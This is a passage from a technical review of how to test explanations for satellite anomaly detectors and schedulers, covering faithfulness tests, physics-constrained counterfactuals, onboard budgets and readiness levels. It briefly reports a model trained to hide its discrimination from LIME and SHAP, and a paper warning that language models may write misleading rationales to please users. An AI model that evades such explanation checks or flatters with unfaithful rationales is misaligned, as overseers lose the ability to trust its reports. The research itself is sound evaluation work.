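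A measure of size can also miss a change that an operator would notice. If the two tallest bars go from 5.1 and 5.0 to 5.0 and 5.1, the charts are only 0.14 apart, but a different channel is now on top. Hwang and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared repeated runs. They also compared the sets of top three features by intersection over union. Two charts that share two of their top three channels score 2/4, or 0.5.

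An explainer can be perfectly stable and still useless, for example if it ranks motor current first for every window. If the explainer uses sampling, its charts will also vary somewhat between runs on the same input. Authors should therefore report how often the top channel stays the same after perturbation, and how often it stays the same across repeated runs on the unchanged window. If it stays the same in 80% of windows after noise is added and in only 82% after the random seed is changed, sampling is the main source of the instability.

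### Test 4: recovering a planted cause

All of these tests suffer from the lack of a correct answer to compare with. A team can create one by building a predictor that relies on a known false cause. Sarpong and Commey describe such a procedure for text classifiers. For a wheel classifier trained on labelled faults, it could work like this:

1. Add a small ripple to the temperature of wheel 2 in every training window labelled as faulty, and in no others.
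2. Train the classifier.
3. Check that it uses the ripple, by adding the ripple to healthy windows and seeing whether they now raise alarms.
4. Compute charts for these false alarms and count how often the temperature of wheel 2 comes first.

The test measures whether the explainer finds a channel that the predictor is known to use. With sixteen channels, an explainer that picked one at random would be right about 6% of the time. One that always put motor current first would never be right, no matter how stable its charts were.

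Step 3 is essential because a faithful explainer should ignore the ripple if the classifier has ignored it. Planting the cause in the data the predictor learns from also matters, because synthetic faults added to the input of a finished detector, like those of Capelli and colleagues, test how well the detector and the explanation locate a fault together.

Planted causes are usually simpler than what a model learns from real data, so success with one ripple doesn't show that the explainer would reveal a subtle interaction between current and speed. Stefanowski describes Guidotti's experiments with known answers, in which explainers that produce rules missed more of the relevant features as the number of features grew, and other explainers gave features the wrong weights. Authors should report the share of charts that rank the planted cause first. As with anomalies, they should also report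 both the number of windows and the number of different causes. The autoencoder trains without labels, so it would need a different test design.

### Why explainers disagree

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features. But LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP, and the correlation between their orderings of the eight shared features was 0.43, meaning they ordered 20 of the 28 pairs the same way and 8 the opposite way. The study warns against averaging the two rankings because the result would not represent a consensus.

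Much of this disagreement arises because the methods compute different things. SHAP averages over combinations of present and absent features, whereas LIME's result depends on the size of the neighbourhood it uses around the input. *XALIGN* (2026) lists cases where such methods are likely to disagree, including curved decision boundaries, feature interactions, and regions with little data. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy every property on a short list of reasonable ones, so better software won't remove all disagreement.

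They suggest first checking whether both methods explain the same output, with the same features, reference and treatment of absent features, and whether larger samples would bring their results closer together. Authors should report that the methods disagree in substance only if these checks find no simpler reason. The two charts for the two-input detector use different references, so an engineer shouldn't spend time working out which is wrong.

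Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the predictor with artificial inputs. Researchers exploited this by training a model to discriminate on realistic data but not on artificial inputs, so neither method's explanations revealed the discrimination.

Sometimes explanations differ because the predictors do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction for the same case. Across 20 datasets, at least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of the pairs, and 8.0% of pairs had no top feature in common. The first figure includes pairs that agree on two of the three features, so it makes the disagreement sound greater than it is. The explainer gave identical results in ten runs on one model, which rules out sampling noise. Two wheel detectors could therefore raise the same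 alarm for different reasons, each with a faithful chart, but at most one of the charts would match what an engineer expects.

Agreement with an expert can't replace the four tests. Stefanowski reports a survey in which 148 people chose the best heatmaps for photographs of animals. One method received 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for the other two. Its score was linked to features respondents had said they expected, such as the stripes of tigers and zebras. The survey measured plausibility carefully, with a pilot study and a uniform display for all three methods, but it did not test whether the networks had used the stripes.

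### Explaining a scheduler with its own constraints

Some predictors allow a stricter kind of explanation. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) studies a scheduler that decides which images a group of Earth-observation satellites should take. A satellite can fulfil a customer's order only if it passes over the target, has room to store the image and later passes a ground station to send it down. The scheduler is a solver, a program that looks for the most valuable plan that satisfies a list of constraints. Because the constraints are explicit, Khan derives the explanations directly from them.

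Suppose an operator asks why order A is missing from the plan. The program adds a constraint that A must be included and runs the solver again. If a plan now exists, A was possible but not worth it, and the explanation lists the orders it would displace and the value lost. If no plan exists, the program looks for a minimal conflict:

1. Remove one constraint and check whether a plan exists.
2. If there is still no plan, that constraint was not needed for the conflict, so leave it out for good.
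3. If a plan appears, the constraint was needed, so put it back.
4. Repeat for every other constraint.

The remaining constraints cannot all be satisfied, but removing any one of them resolves that conflict. They need not be the smallest such set or the only one. If a second, separate conflict also blocks the order, resolving the first won't unblock it.

A conflict shows the operator what blocks the order, and a minimal correction shows the lowest-penalty way to unblock it. The operator may be able to accept more cloud, book another ground contact or reduce the storage reserve, and each change Δᵢ has a penalty wᵢ. The method finds the changes with the lowest total penalty Σ wᵢ(|Δᵢ|) for which a plan including A exists, then solves the full problem again to confirm the result.

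Khan tested the explanations on one constructed case with three satellites and ten orders. Two satellites could not reach the only ground station. Each image needed 1.8 GB, and each satellite had 1.6 GB free. The scheduler accepted one order, left out two that were not worth the displacement, and could not fit the other seven. Khan scored the seven resulting conflicts on four metrics:

- soundness: all 15 cited constraints were real parts of the model and necessary to their conflicts;
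- minimality: the conflicts had 2.1 constraints on average and at most 3;
- counterfactual validity: after a change aimed at the cited constraints, all seven orders became possible;
- stability: eight runs with different seeds gave identical explanations in all 28 pairs.

Khan acknowledges that the algorithm guarantees soundness and stability by design, so those scores mainly show that the program works. The counterfactual result is more informative, because a second conflict could have kept an order out. However, the test used simple changes, such as adding storage, and did not run the search for the cheapest correction.

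For comparison, Khan built a post-hoc explainer that inspects the finished plan without access to the solver. For each order, it reports only the satellite pass with the fewest obstacles. In 2 of the 7 orders, it reported a missing ground contact when full storage was the only obstacle. An operator might have paid for an extra contact and still not got the image. In all three orders where a missing contact and full storage were jointly responsible, it reported only the missing contact.

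These percentages come from very few orders in a case designed to produce this pattern. Even if the seven orders were a random sample, the 95% interval for the 29% would run from about 4% to 71%. Khan also treated the solver-based explanations as correct, and accepts that a post-hoc explainer that examined every pass might blame fewer irrelevant causes. The incomplete explanations may be less harmful than they sound because, according to Khan's analysis, fixing either cause would have made those three orders possible. An operator who arranged the missing contact would have succeeded, but might have overlooked an easier way to free some storage.

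All of these scores measure correctness relative to the solver's constraint model. If the model records 1.6 GB of free storage when the satellite has 2 GB, the explanation will give a valid proof of a false conclusion, that the order doesn't fit. An operator would need evidence about the satellite to notice the error. No operators took part in the study, so it is also unknown whether the explanations improve planning.

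### Rationales written by language models

Teams increasingly use language models to put explanations into words. The wheel team might give a model the SHAP chart and get back a sentence such as "The alarm is due to high current in wheel 3, which suggests bearing wear." Even if the chart is faithful to the detector, the sentence may not be faithful to the chart. The chart may support the claim about current, but the language model added the claim about bearing wear.

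A summary can also mislead by omission. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the language model received only the four most important features. The top five accounted for 67.4% of the total attribution, so even a perfect summary of those four would omit at least 32.6% of it.

When the language model is itself the predictor, there may be no chart to compare with. The model gives an answer and then writes a rationale, but the rationale need not describe how the model reached the answer. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that such text reflects genuine introspection, and warns that a model may produce a coherent but misleading account to please the user. Asking for an explanation can also make the predictions worse, so the tester has to check that the model gives the same answer with and without the request.

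Standard tests that delete features in order of importance need adapting for written explanations, which don't provide such a ranking. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares the model's answers and explanations before and after a controlled change to the input, such as adding a biasing hint. For example, a tester might add "the shift leader suspects the temperature sensor" to a question about an alarm. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but doesn't mention the hint in its explanation, the explanation has left out something that influenced the answer.

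*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits the rationale instead. The model first answers a question with its own rationale as context. It then makes the smallest edit to the rationale that would support a different answer, and answers again in a new session with the edited text. The rationale counts as faithful if the answer switches as intended. This shows that the model follows the text it is given, but a model that followed any text would always pass, even if its original rationale had nothing to do with its original answer.

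*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, which can be checked directly. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompts built around rationales made the edits agree better with the evidence people had marked, but less faithful to the models' decisions. A team that revised its prompts until engineers liked the rationales could likewise make them less faithful without noticing.

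By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanation of one answer helped a second model predict the first model's answer to a related question. In the paper's example, a language model assesses two patients for heart disease, and its answer changes with the patient's age. A good explanation of the first answer would mention age, making the change predictable. The model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model has some knowledge of its own behaviour that other models lack.

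The wheel team could show engineers an alarm, with or without the written rationale, and ask whether the detector would still raise it if the motor current were 10% lower. The difference in correct predictions would measure how much the rationale helps them predict the detector's behavior. This average gain is worth reporting, although it does not show that any particular rationale is faithful.

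## Physical constraints on the explanation and on the host system

An engineer asked whether the wheel detector would still raise its alarm with 10% less motor current might object that a real wheel's current would not drop that much without something else changing. The detector will return a result anyway, because it can score any sixteen columns of numbers, including ones no wheel could produce.

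The physical-constraints item covers two unrelated requirements, that the explanation agree with physics and that the explainer be able to run on the satellite's hardware. Evidence for one doesn't count towards the other, but they are easily confused because "feasible" is used for both. *Physics-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Large-Scale Multivariate Time Series* (Patil, Ji and Aydin, 2026) uses it for counterfactuals that agree with solar physics, while Capelli and colleagues use it for software that a satellite can run.

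### Inputs that no satellite could produce

Suppose a satellite is in the Earth's shadow, where its solar panels produce no power and it runs on its battery alone. If the payload draws 200 W and the battery voltage is 25 V, the battery current must be 200 / 25 = 8 A, ignoring losses and other equipment.

An explainer might test the importance of battery current by setting it to zero and leaving the other channels unchanged. The detector then scores a physically impossible input, in which the satellite's payload draws 200 W with no power source. Its training data contained no such input, so the score could be almost anything, and the importance assigned to battery current depends partly on that score.

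One way to avoid impossible inputs is to replace coupled channels together, in this case the battery current and the payload power. The chart then has one bar for the pair and can't show which channel mattered. Attribution methods use impossible inputs only as intermediate steps, but a counterfactual presents the impossible input as the explanation. For example, "With a battery current of zero there would have been no alarm" describes a state the operator can't bring about while the payload is running.

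Real telemetry can also contain physically impossible combinations. If the current sensor fails and reads zero, the telemetry shows a payload operating without current, and a good detector should raise an alarm. The constraint therefore applies to the counterfactual, which is supposed to describe normal operation, and not to the original window.

### Constraints in a counterfactual search

A search can include physics as a penalty. If d is the distance between the original input x and the counterfactual x′, and V measures how badly x′ breaks the constraint, the explainer looks for an x′ that changes the prediction and minimises:

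d(x, x′) + λ × V(x′)

The weight λ determines the penalty for a violation. In a hypothetical example, a detector raises an alarm whenever the battery current exceeds 6 A. A change of 1 A or 25 W counts as one unit of distance, and a power imbalance of 25 W counts as one unit of violation.

| Counterfactual | Distance | Violation | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 A with the payload at 200 W | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
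| 6 A with the payload at 150 W | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The search returns the impossible counterfactual when λ = 0.5, because that one is closer to the original, and the possible one when λ = 2. If the only detail in a paper is that its search "includes physical constraints", readers cannot tell which counterfactual the search would return.

Alternatively, the explainer can use a hard limit, minimising only the distance and rejecting every candidate with V(x′) > ε, where ε is a small tolerance for sensor noise. It can also avoid the problem by varying only the payload power and calculating the current from it. Hard limits guarantee that any answer obeys the stated constraints, but there may be no answer. For example, if the mission can't run the payload below 160 W, no admissible counterfactual brings the current down to 6 A. Authors should report how often this happens, since it is useful to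 know when no answer exists.

### Counterfactuals for solar particle events

Patil and colleagues used penalties to explain predictions of solar energetic particle events, which are bursts of fast protons and ions from the Sun that can damage satellites and endanger astronauts. Their dataset covers 341 events from 1986 to 2017 and includes US weather satellite measurements of the flux of protons above 10, 50 and 100 MeV (million electronvolts). They averaged the flux above each energy over windows of 6 to 360 minutes and trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to tell events from non-events.

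They specified three constraints:

- Order: in every window, the flux above 10 MeV must be at least as high as the flux above 50 MeV, which must be at least as high as the flux above 100 MeV.
- Range: each value must stay between the lowest and highest values in the historical data for that channel and window.
- Smoothness: a channel must not jump by more than a set amount between neighbouring windows.

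The order constraint is the firmest, because every proton above 100 MeV is also above 10 MeV. The range constraint is weaker, because a record event would fall outside the historical limits without violating any law of physics.

The search minimises this sum:

‖x′ − x‖₁ + λ₁ L_valid + λ₂ P_order + λ₃ P_range

The first term adds up the changes to all features. L_valid penalises a candidate that fails to change the prediction, P_order counts the windows in the wrong order, and P_range counts the values out of range. The sum has no smoothness term. Instead, the program applies a rolling average to the finished counterfactual, which could in principle reverse the change in prediction.

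For comparison, the team ran DiCE, the general counterfactual tool that they had extended. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Measure | With constraints | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original (lower is better) | 4.42 ± 5.82 | 27.93 ± 8.89 |
| Share of features left unchanged | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| Diversity of the alternatives | 5.49 ± 7.02 | 23.49 ± 4.40 |
| Runtime (no unit given) | 3.62 ± 0.29 | 6.99 ± 15.75 |

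The constrained counterfactuals were 84% closer to the original on average, but much less varied. Average runtime fell by 48%, but the standard deviation of DiCE's runtime is more than twice its mean, so a few very slow cases probably account for much of the difference.

None of these measures shows whether the counterfactuals obey physics. The paper gives no violation rate for either method, although counting the windows that were in the wrong order would have been easy. Since the constraints enter as penalties, the search can still accept a violation if it reduces the distance enough. The team chose the weights by balancing distance, sparsity and diversity, without considering the number of violations. Staying close to a real window makes gross violations less likely, but the team gave closeness a high weight in its own method and did not report the weights for DiCE, so some of the improvement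 may not come from the physical constraints.

Patil and colleagues also report a "fidelity" of 1.0, meaning that the random forest put every counterfactual in the intended class. The search rewards this outcome, so the figure mainly shows that the search worked.

A useful addition is a procedure that turns the changed averages back into a full curve, which a solar physicist can inspect more easily than a list of numbers. It shifts the points in each window until their mean matches the counterfactual, then averages the shifts where windows overlap. This averaging can move a window's mean away from its counterfactual value. Suppose one window covers points 1 to 4 and needs a shift of +4, while another covers points 3 to 6 and needs none. Points 1 and 2 move by 4, and points 3 and 4 move by 2, so the first window's mean rises by 3 instead of 4. The final curve may therefore no longer change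 the prediction, so authors who use such a procedure should run the predictor on that curve.

### Obeying physics and matching the predictor

A physically valid explanation can hide the fact that a predictor ignores physical constraints. The hypothetical battery detector uses only current. The constrained search returns "6 A with the payload at 150 W", and the detector would indeed raise no alarm there. An operator could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the detector takes payload power into account. The detector would also raise no alarm at 6 A with the payload at 200 W, even though 50 W would then have no source and the current sensor may well be broken. A search that rejects impossible states will never reveal this weakness.

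An operator needs the constrained counterfactual, because it describes something that could happen. A developer also needs the unconstrained one, because it can expose a relationship the predictor failed to learn. Authors should therefore report violation rates for both. A high rate without constraints raises doubts about the predictor, and a high rate with constraints shows the penalties are too weak.

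Studies should list each constraint with its source (a law, a hardware rating or a historical range), say whether it is applied as a penalty or a hard limit, and give its weight or tolerance. Readers need these details to check a claim that the explanations are "physically plausible".

### Running the explainer on board

*A review of machine learning in embedded space systems* (2026) describes limited power, memory and processing as major challenges for machine learning on very small satellites, and lists resilience to radiation as an open research issue. The entries in this table are invented.

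| Report | Satellite example | Claim that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Flight processor, shared with attitude control | The explainer runs on board |
| Time per explanation | Median 8 s, slowest 1% over 60 s | The explanation arrives before the decision |
| Peak memory | 300 MB of the 512 MB available | The explainer can run beside other software |
| Energy | 40 J per explanation | The power budget allows it |
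| Radiation | Charts rechecked after simulated memory errors | The charts stay correct in orbit |
| Data sent | 400 bytes per explanation | The explanation fits into one ground contact |

A first estimate of the time needs only multiplication. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), a paper on explanations in mobile networks, divides the delay of each decision into three parts:

T_total = T_inference + T_explanation + T_communication

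For SHAP, the explanation time is roughly the number of model runs times the duration of one run, so 2,000 runs at 4 ms each take 8 s. On a satellite with a 1 s control cycle, the explanation would arrive eight cycles late. Even if the processor did nothing else, only 250 runs would fit into one cycle, and the detector itself needs one of them, which leaves 249 for the explanation.

Authors should report the number of model runs as well as the explainer's settings. The KernelSHAP chart in the earlier example used 1,024 combinations of channels and 100 reference windows, which required 102,400 runs, or almost seven minutes at 4 ms each.

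Running the model on many inputs at once saves time but takes more memory. In tests on industrial sensor data, *ShaTS* (2025) found that KernelSHAP frequently exceeded a graphics processor's 16 GB memory limit and missed the real-time requirement more often than the paper's own method, which groups inputs by sensor.

The choice of predictor can matter even more. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) compared detectors of attacks on network-connected household and industrial devices. Explaining 5,000 cases with TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, took 700.8 s for a random forest (about 140 ms per case) and 1.5 s for XGBoost, another method that combines many trees (about 0.3 ms per case). The two detectors performed almost equally well on a test with equal numbers of attacks and normal cases. But XGBoost's explanations were less stable, as small perturbations caused more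 changes among the top features. Tolay ran each timing once, on a ten-core desktop-class processor, and warns against treating the results as measurements of a small device.

Explaining fewer cases also saves time. Tolay tested rules for choosing which cases to explain, tuned to still cover most of the attacks the detector missed. On the balanced test, covering about 90% of missed attacks reduced computation by 28–32%, and covering about 95% reduced it by 15–23%. The savings were much smaller on the original data, where attacks made up 95% of cases. In satellite telemetry, by contrast, almost every window is normal, so only about one in a thousand of the wheel detector's windows would need an explanation. However, a fault that the detector missed would get no explanation unless someone asked for one later.

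Multiplying the time for one model run by the number of runs an explanation needs can't replace a measurement on the real hardware. In *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026), a small computer near the sensors predicts when refrigerated goods will get too warm. The model takes 228 ms to run, and SHAP adds about 195 ms when the system predicts a problem. Multiplication would have greatly overestimated the SHAP time, which is shorter than a single model run.

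Energy may be a smaller obstacle than time. An explainer that draws an extra 5 W for 8 s uses 40 J, which the 200 W payload consumes in a fifth of a second. Always-on hardware also used most of the energy in the refrigeration study. The conclusion would be different for an explainer that ran continuously.

Radiation can flip bits in a satellite's memory. If it corrupts the explainer's reference data, every later chart may be wrong while the detector continues to work normally, and no alarm would reveal the error. A team can deliberately flip bits on the ground and check whether the software detects the change, for example by comparing a checksum of the reference data with a stored value.

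Capelli and colleagues describe the extra computing for their onboard explanations as marginal, but give no figures for latency, memory or power.

### Sending the explanation to the ground

A detailed explanation may take too long to transmit. A map with one value for each of 100 channels and 1,000 time steps, at 4 bytes per value, has a size of:

100 × 1,000 × 4 = 400,000 bytes = 400 kB

The map for 100 channels is 3.2 million bits, so it takes 320 s to send over a 10 kbit/s link. That is more than half of a ten-minute contact, during which the satellite also has to send its ordinary telemetry. Spacecraft have thousands of channels, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026). With 3,000 channels, the same map would take 2 hours and 40 minutes to send.

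The satellite could instead send one total per channel, which takes 400 bytes and about a third of a second for 100 channels. But the totals lose information. If a channel contributes +5 early in the window and −5 later, its total is zero and its bar has no height. Authors should therefore run their faithfulness tests on the version that operators receive.

It is often better not to send the explanation from the satellite. The explanation is a map with one value for each value in the telemetry window, so at the same precision the map and the window are the same size. If the satellite is going to send the telemetry anyway, a computer on the ground with a copy of the detector can produce the map from it.

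*Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) expresses this choice as a weighted sum of computing time and communication time:

cost = α × T_compute + β × T_communication

The weights depend on whether speed or power matters more. For a satellite, the communication time should include the wait for the next ground contact, which can easily be longer than everything else combined.

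### When the explanation can wait

An explanation must be ready before any decision that depends on it. If a spacecraft's onboard software uses an explanation to choose which reaction wheel to isolate, the explanation must be ready within the control cycle. If an operator makes the choice at the next ground contact, it must be ready by then. If the software has already acted on the alarm alone, an explanation can still help people review the action, but authors can't claim it supported the decision.

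Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge*, a paper from June, works out this separation for a gateway that protects devices such as cameras and hospital monitors from network attacks. When the detector finds suspicious traffic, a controller can block it temporarily. The explanation follows in parallel and goes into the event log, where an administrator can use it to confirm, narrow, extend or reverse the block. The paper is a proposal and contains no measurements, but its reporting rules would also suit spacecraft:

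- Report the time from the decision to the action separately from the time needed for the explanation.
- State whether the action waits for the explanation.
- Give the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles of each time.
- Report how long explanations wait in a queue.
- Report experiments on datasets separately from those on a live gateway.

Explanations can queue up because alarms often come in bursts. If a failing wheel triggers one alarm a second for a minute, and each explanation takes 8 s, the processor needs 480 s to explain all 60. The last explanation appears about seven minutes after the last alarm. A paper that reported only the 8 s would mislead readers about this delay. Merging the alarms into one event would avoid most of this work.

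This arrangement is safe only if the early action is limited and reversible. On a satellite, software might reduce the load on wheel 3 for a few minutes and let an operator decide whether to retire it. Tolay similarly prefers that a human confirm before the gateway takes disruptive action against critical devices. That person must then either decide without the explanation or wait for it, which adds to the response time.

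Authors who compute explanations on the ground should also show that the detector they explained is the same version as the one on board. One simple check is to send the anomaly score with the telemetry, run the ground copy on the same window, and compare the two scores. A match doesn't prove the models are identical, but a clear mismatch means the chart may not describe the detector on board. They should also report when the chart became available and when the operator decided.

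The refrigeration study shows why Tolay wants live results reported separately. An earlier simulation estimated a sensor-to-prediction delay of 84 ms. On the real hardware, running the model alone took 2.7 times as long, because the simulation had used idealised assumptions about computing and data transmission. A team can replay old telemetry on an office computer to test whether a wheel chart is faithful, but it has to run the explainer on the flight processor, alongside the satellite's other software, to find out whether the chart arrives in time.

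## Validation setting, readiness levels and the words used for them

A team can write "validated" whether it replayed old telemetry on an office computer or ran its explainer on a flight processor, so readers need to know the validation setting. Authors should give a setting for each claim, because a team may have tested its detector in orbit and its charts on a laptop.

### From synthetic data to live use

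| Setting | Wheel example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Generated telemetry with planted faults | Whether the explainer finds a cause that the team knows | Whether real faults look like the planted ones |
| Public benchmark | ESA's telemetry benchmark | How the method compares with others on the same data | Whether the result carries over to this satellite |
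| Archived mission data | The satellite's own telemetry, replayed | How the method copes with real noise, gaps and faults | What operators would have done with the charts |
| Simulator or hardware in the loop | Operators control a simulated satellite, perhaps with a real wheel or processor connected to it | How people and equipment react to each other | Whether the simulated parts behave like the real ones |
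| Shadow operation | The detector runs on live telemetry, but operators don't see its output | How many false alarms it raises, and how it copes with live delays | Whether the charts improve decisions |
| Live use | Operators see the charts and act on them | What happens in service | Whether things would have gone worse without the charts |

The settings become more realistic from top to bottom, but a later setting doesn't replace the earlier ones. Archived telemetry is real, but it doesn't change in response to the operator, even if the operator retires wheel 3 during a replay. A simulator does respond, but its faults are generated by a mathematical model. A test that plants a known cause needs artificial data, however mature the system is.

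Shadow operation can sound more impressive than it is, because a team could truthfully report six months of successful shadow operation even if no fault occurred in that time. The invented wheel mission had three real faults in two years, so six months would be expected to include 0.75 faults. If faults occur at random, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.75), or about 47%. The detector raises about 526 false alarms a year, so the same six months would produce about 260, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 12% if the alarms are independent.

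In live use, once operators retire a wheel because of an alarm, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Shadow operation keeps the wheel in service, which makes it easier to find out later whether the alarm was right.

Few space projects can test extensively in live use. NASA's handbook on models and simulations (2026) explains that many of the agency's systems are one of a kind and that a failure can kill people or end a mission. NASA relies more heavily on models than commercial aviation does, because commercial aviation can reduce risk with hours of flight tests. A spacecraft study that tests only in a simulator may therefore have gone as far as it reasonably could, but its claims depend on how good the simulator is.

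### How NASA judges a simulator

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It assesses a simulator separately from the results of using it.

Five factors describe the simulator: where the data used to build it came from, whether the software correctly implements the design (verification), whether its output matches reality (validation), what technical reviews it went through, and how well the team managed its development. Another six describe a set of results: whether the simulator suits this use, where the inputs came from, how uncertain the results are, how sensitive they are to changes in the inputs, and again the technical reviews and the management.

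Each factor gets a level from 0 to 4, and a simulator has to meet every condition for a level to reach it. NASA also advises against combining the factors, because they are largely independent. For example, good project management can't make up for never having compared the simulator with a real wheel.

The validation factor matters most for an explainability study. The wheel examples are invented.

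| Level | Condition for validation | Wheel simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | The paper mentions only "a high-fidelity simulator" |
| 1 | The concept is correct and suits the intended use | Engineers agree that the friction equations fit the problem |
| 2 | Results match a representative system | The team compared it with a similar wheel on a laboratory bench |
| 3 | Results match the real system in a representative environment | The team compared it with the flight wheel in a vacuum chamber |
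| 4 | Results match the real system in its operating environment | The team compared it with the flight wheel in orbit |

Higher levels also require wider coverage. Level 2 requires a match for some of the important outputs, and level 4 for all outputs over the full range of operation. A comparison with orbital data from sunlit periods alone would therefore not be enough for level 4. However, the standard allows a simulator to reach a level by matching a more detailed simulation that has already reached it, so even a level 4 simulator may never have been compared directly with a wheel in orbit.

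For a simulation to match a measurement, their uncertainty ranges must at least overlap. Beyond that, the project has to set its own criteria. Suppose the simulator predicts a motor current of 1.0 ± 0.3 A and the real wheel draws 1.4 ± 0.2 A. The ranges overlap between 1.2 and 1.3 A, so the simulator meets the minimum. But if a worn bearing raises the current by 0.2 A, the 0.4 A difference between simulator and wheel is twice the change that the detector is meant to detect. The criteria here should therefore depend on the size of the fault.

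A simulator validated for one purpose can be unsuitable for another. Engineers may have validated it for training operators to turn the satellite, but never checked whether it accurately simulates motor current under bearing wear. The first time a simulator is used for a new purpose, it reaches only level 1 on the suitability factor, whatever its validation level.

According to the 2026 handbook, a surrogate model, which learns to imitate a slower simulation, takes on all of that simulation's assumptions and limitations and adds some of its own. The friction classifier of Penacho Riveiros and colleagues learned from simulator data, so it could inherit the simulator's faults in the same way. For AI models that predict how a real system will respond, NASA asks where the training data came from, how the developers built and trained the model, and how it performs on independent data. The handbook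 also suggests checking whether the data include abnormal conditions, whether they contain coincidental patterns, and whether they are "too clean" to prepare the model for noisy inputs.

### Technology readiness levels

NASA also introduced the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operation). *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), a paper on classifying the readiness of AI systems, describes how a European Commission project adapted the scale to AI. Levels 1 to 4 correspond to laboratory conditions, 5 and 6 to a relevant environment or simulated operation, and 7 to 9 to the operational environment.

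A relevant environment reproduces the conditions that matter most for the technology, while the operational environment is where the system does its job. For a reaction wheel, a vacuum chamber that cycles between hot and cold may be a relevant environment. For an explainer, the conditions that matter are the flight processor, telemetry with realistic noise and gaps, and an operator with ten minutes to decide, since a vacuum doesn't affect the explainer's logic. Authors who claim level 5 or 6 should say which of these conditions they reproduced.

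*AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for experiments in orbit and on other planets, also considers the human support available during a test. Its example is a field robot that engineers repair after every run, which hasn't shown that it could work for months without them. Similarly, if developers restart the wheel detector every morning of a shadow run, their paper should say so.

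A readiness level also means little unless the authors name the scale. A model demonstrated within a larger workflow is at level 6 on the TRL scale but at level 5 on a machine-learning version that starts at 0. The name "AI Readiness Level" is ambiguous because at least three scales have it. On one of them, designed for national security, a commercially mature system at TRL 9 can score as low as 1.

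### RAIL: a level from a written description

Vasquez and colleagues combined three earlier frameworks into a nine-level scale, which an assessor can apply to a written description without seeing the system. The right-hand column roughly matches the six settings above.

| Level | Evidence required | Nearest setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles, but no experiment | None |
| 2 | Exploratory experiments on sample or synthetic data | Synthetic data |
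| 3 | Proof of principle with defined measures | Public benchmark |
| 4 | Components working together under controlled conditions | Laboratory simulator |
| 5 | Tests on real, representative data in a relevant environment | Archived mission data |
| 6 | Demonstration in a larger workflow, to people outside the research team | Simulator or hardware in the loop |
| 7 | Prototype in the operational environment | Shadow operation or a live pilot |
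| 8 | Complete system, verified and qualified or certified | Live use |
| 9 | Sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance | Live use |

Five rules limit the level that a description can earn:

- The least mature essential component sets the level of the whole system.
- Plans earn nothing.
- A component doesn't bring its maturity with it from another system.
- If the assessor is unsure between two neighbouring levels, the lower one applies.
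- If the claim is broader than the evidence, the level is the one that the evidence supports for the broad claim.

Gaps elsewhere can lower the level further. The assessor checks six areas: the specification, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge and the learning method. Each receives a cap c of 9 (no gap), 6 or 4. If ℓ is the level that the test environment supports, then:

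level = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ)

The last term, ρ, is 7 for a system in a regulated field without stated certification, and 9 otherwise. In the RAIL software, one language-model agent finds ℓ while six others each look for gaps in one area, without seeing each other's answers. An ordinary program calculates the minimum. A final agent reviews the result, which it can lower but not raise.

The team tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution. The assessed level depended on the method used. RAIL gave the theses an average level of 4.5, while a single prompt gave 4.7 with either RAIL's scale or the original TRL scale. With the European adaptation for AI, a single prompt gave 6.2 and put six of the ten theses at level 7. No experts had rated the theses, so the test can't show how accurate RAIL is.

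One of those six had reconstructed a single object with a real stereo camera. The model's output included the caveat that one object left the generality of the result uncertain, but still assigned level 7. Most of these theses are unlikely to have had a prototype in its operational environment, so the 6.2 is probably too high, but this doesn't show that 4.5 is right. The closest thing to an accuracy figure is for an earlier language-model assistant that Vasquez and colleagues describe, which matched the experts' level for four of eight prototypes and was one level off for another three.

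### What to do when a paper is silent

RAIL lowers a level only if the description explicitly states a gap. Missing information leaves the level unchanged. This avoids penalising short descriptions, but it can reward authors for not reporting gaps. For example, RAIL lowered a thesis on detecting tomatoes from level 5 to level 4 because it stated that the classes in its real validation data were unbalanced. Without that statement, the thesis would presumably have stayed at level 5.

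NASA takes the opposite approach when it assesses simulators, assigning level 0 if the evidence is insufficient. An earlier edition of the standard, quoted in the agency's software engineering handbook, similarly required teams to document whatever they did and to state clearly if they did nothing.

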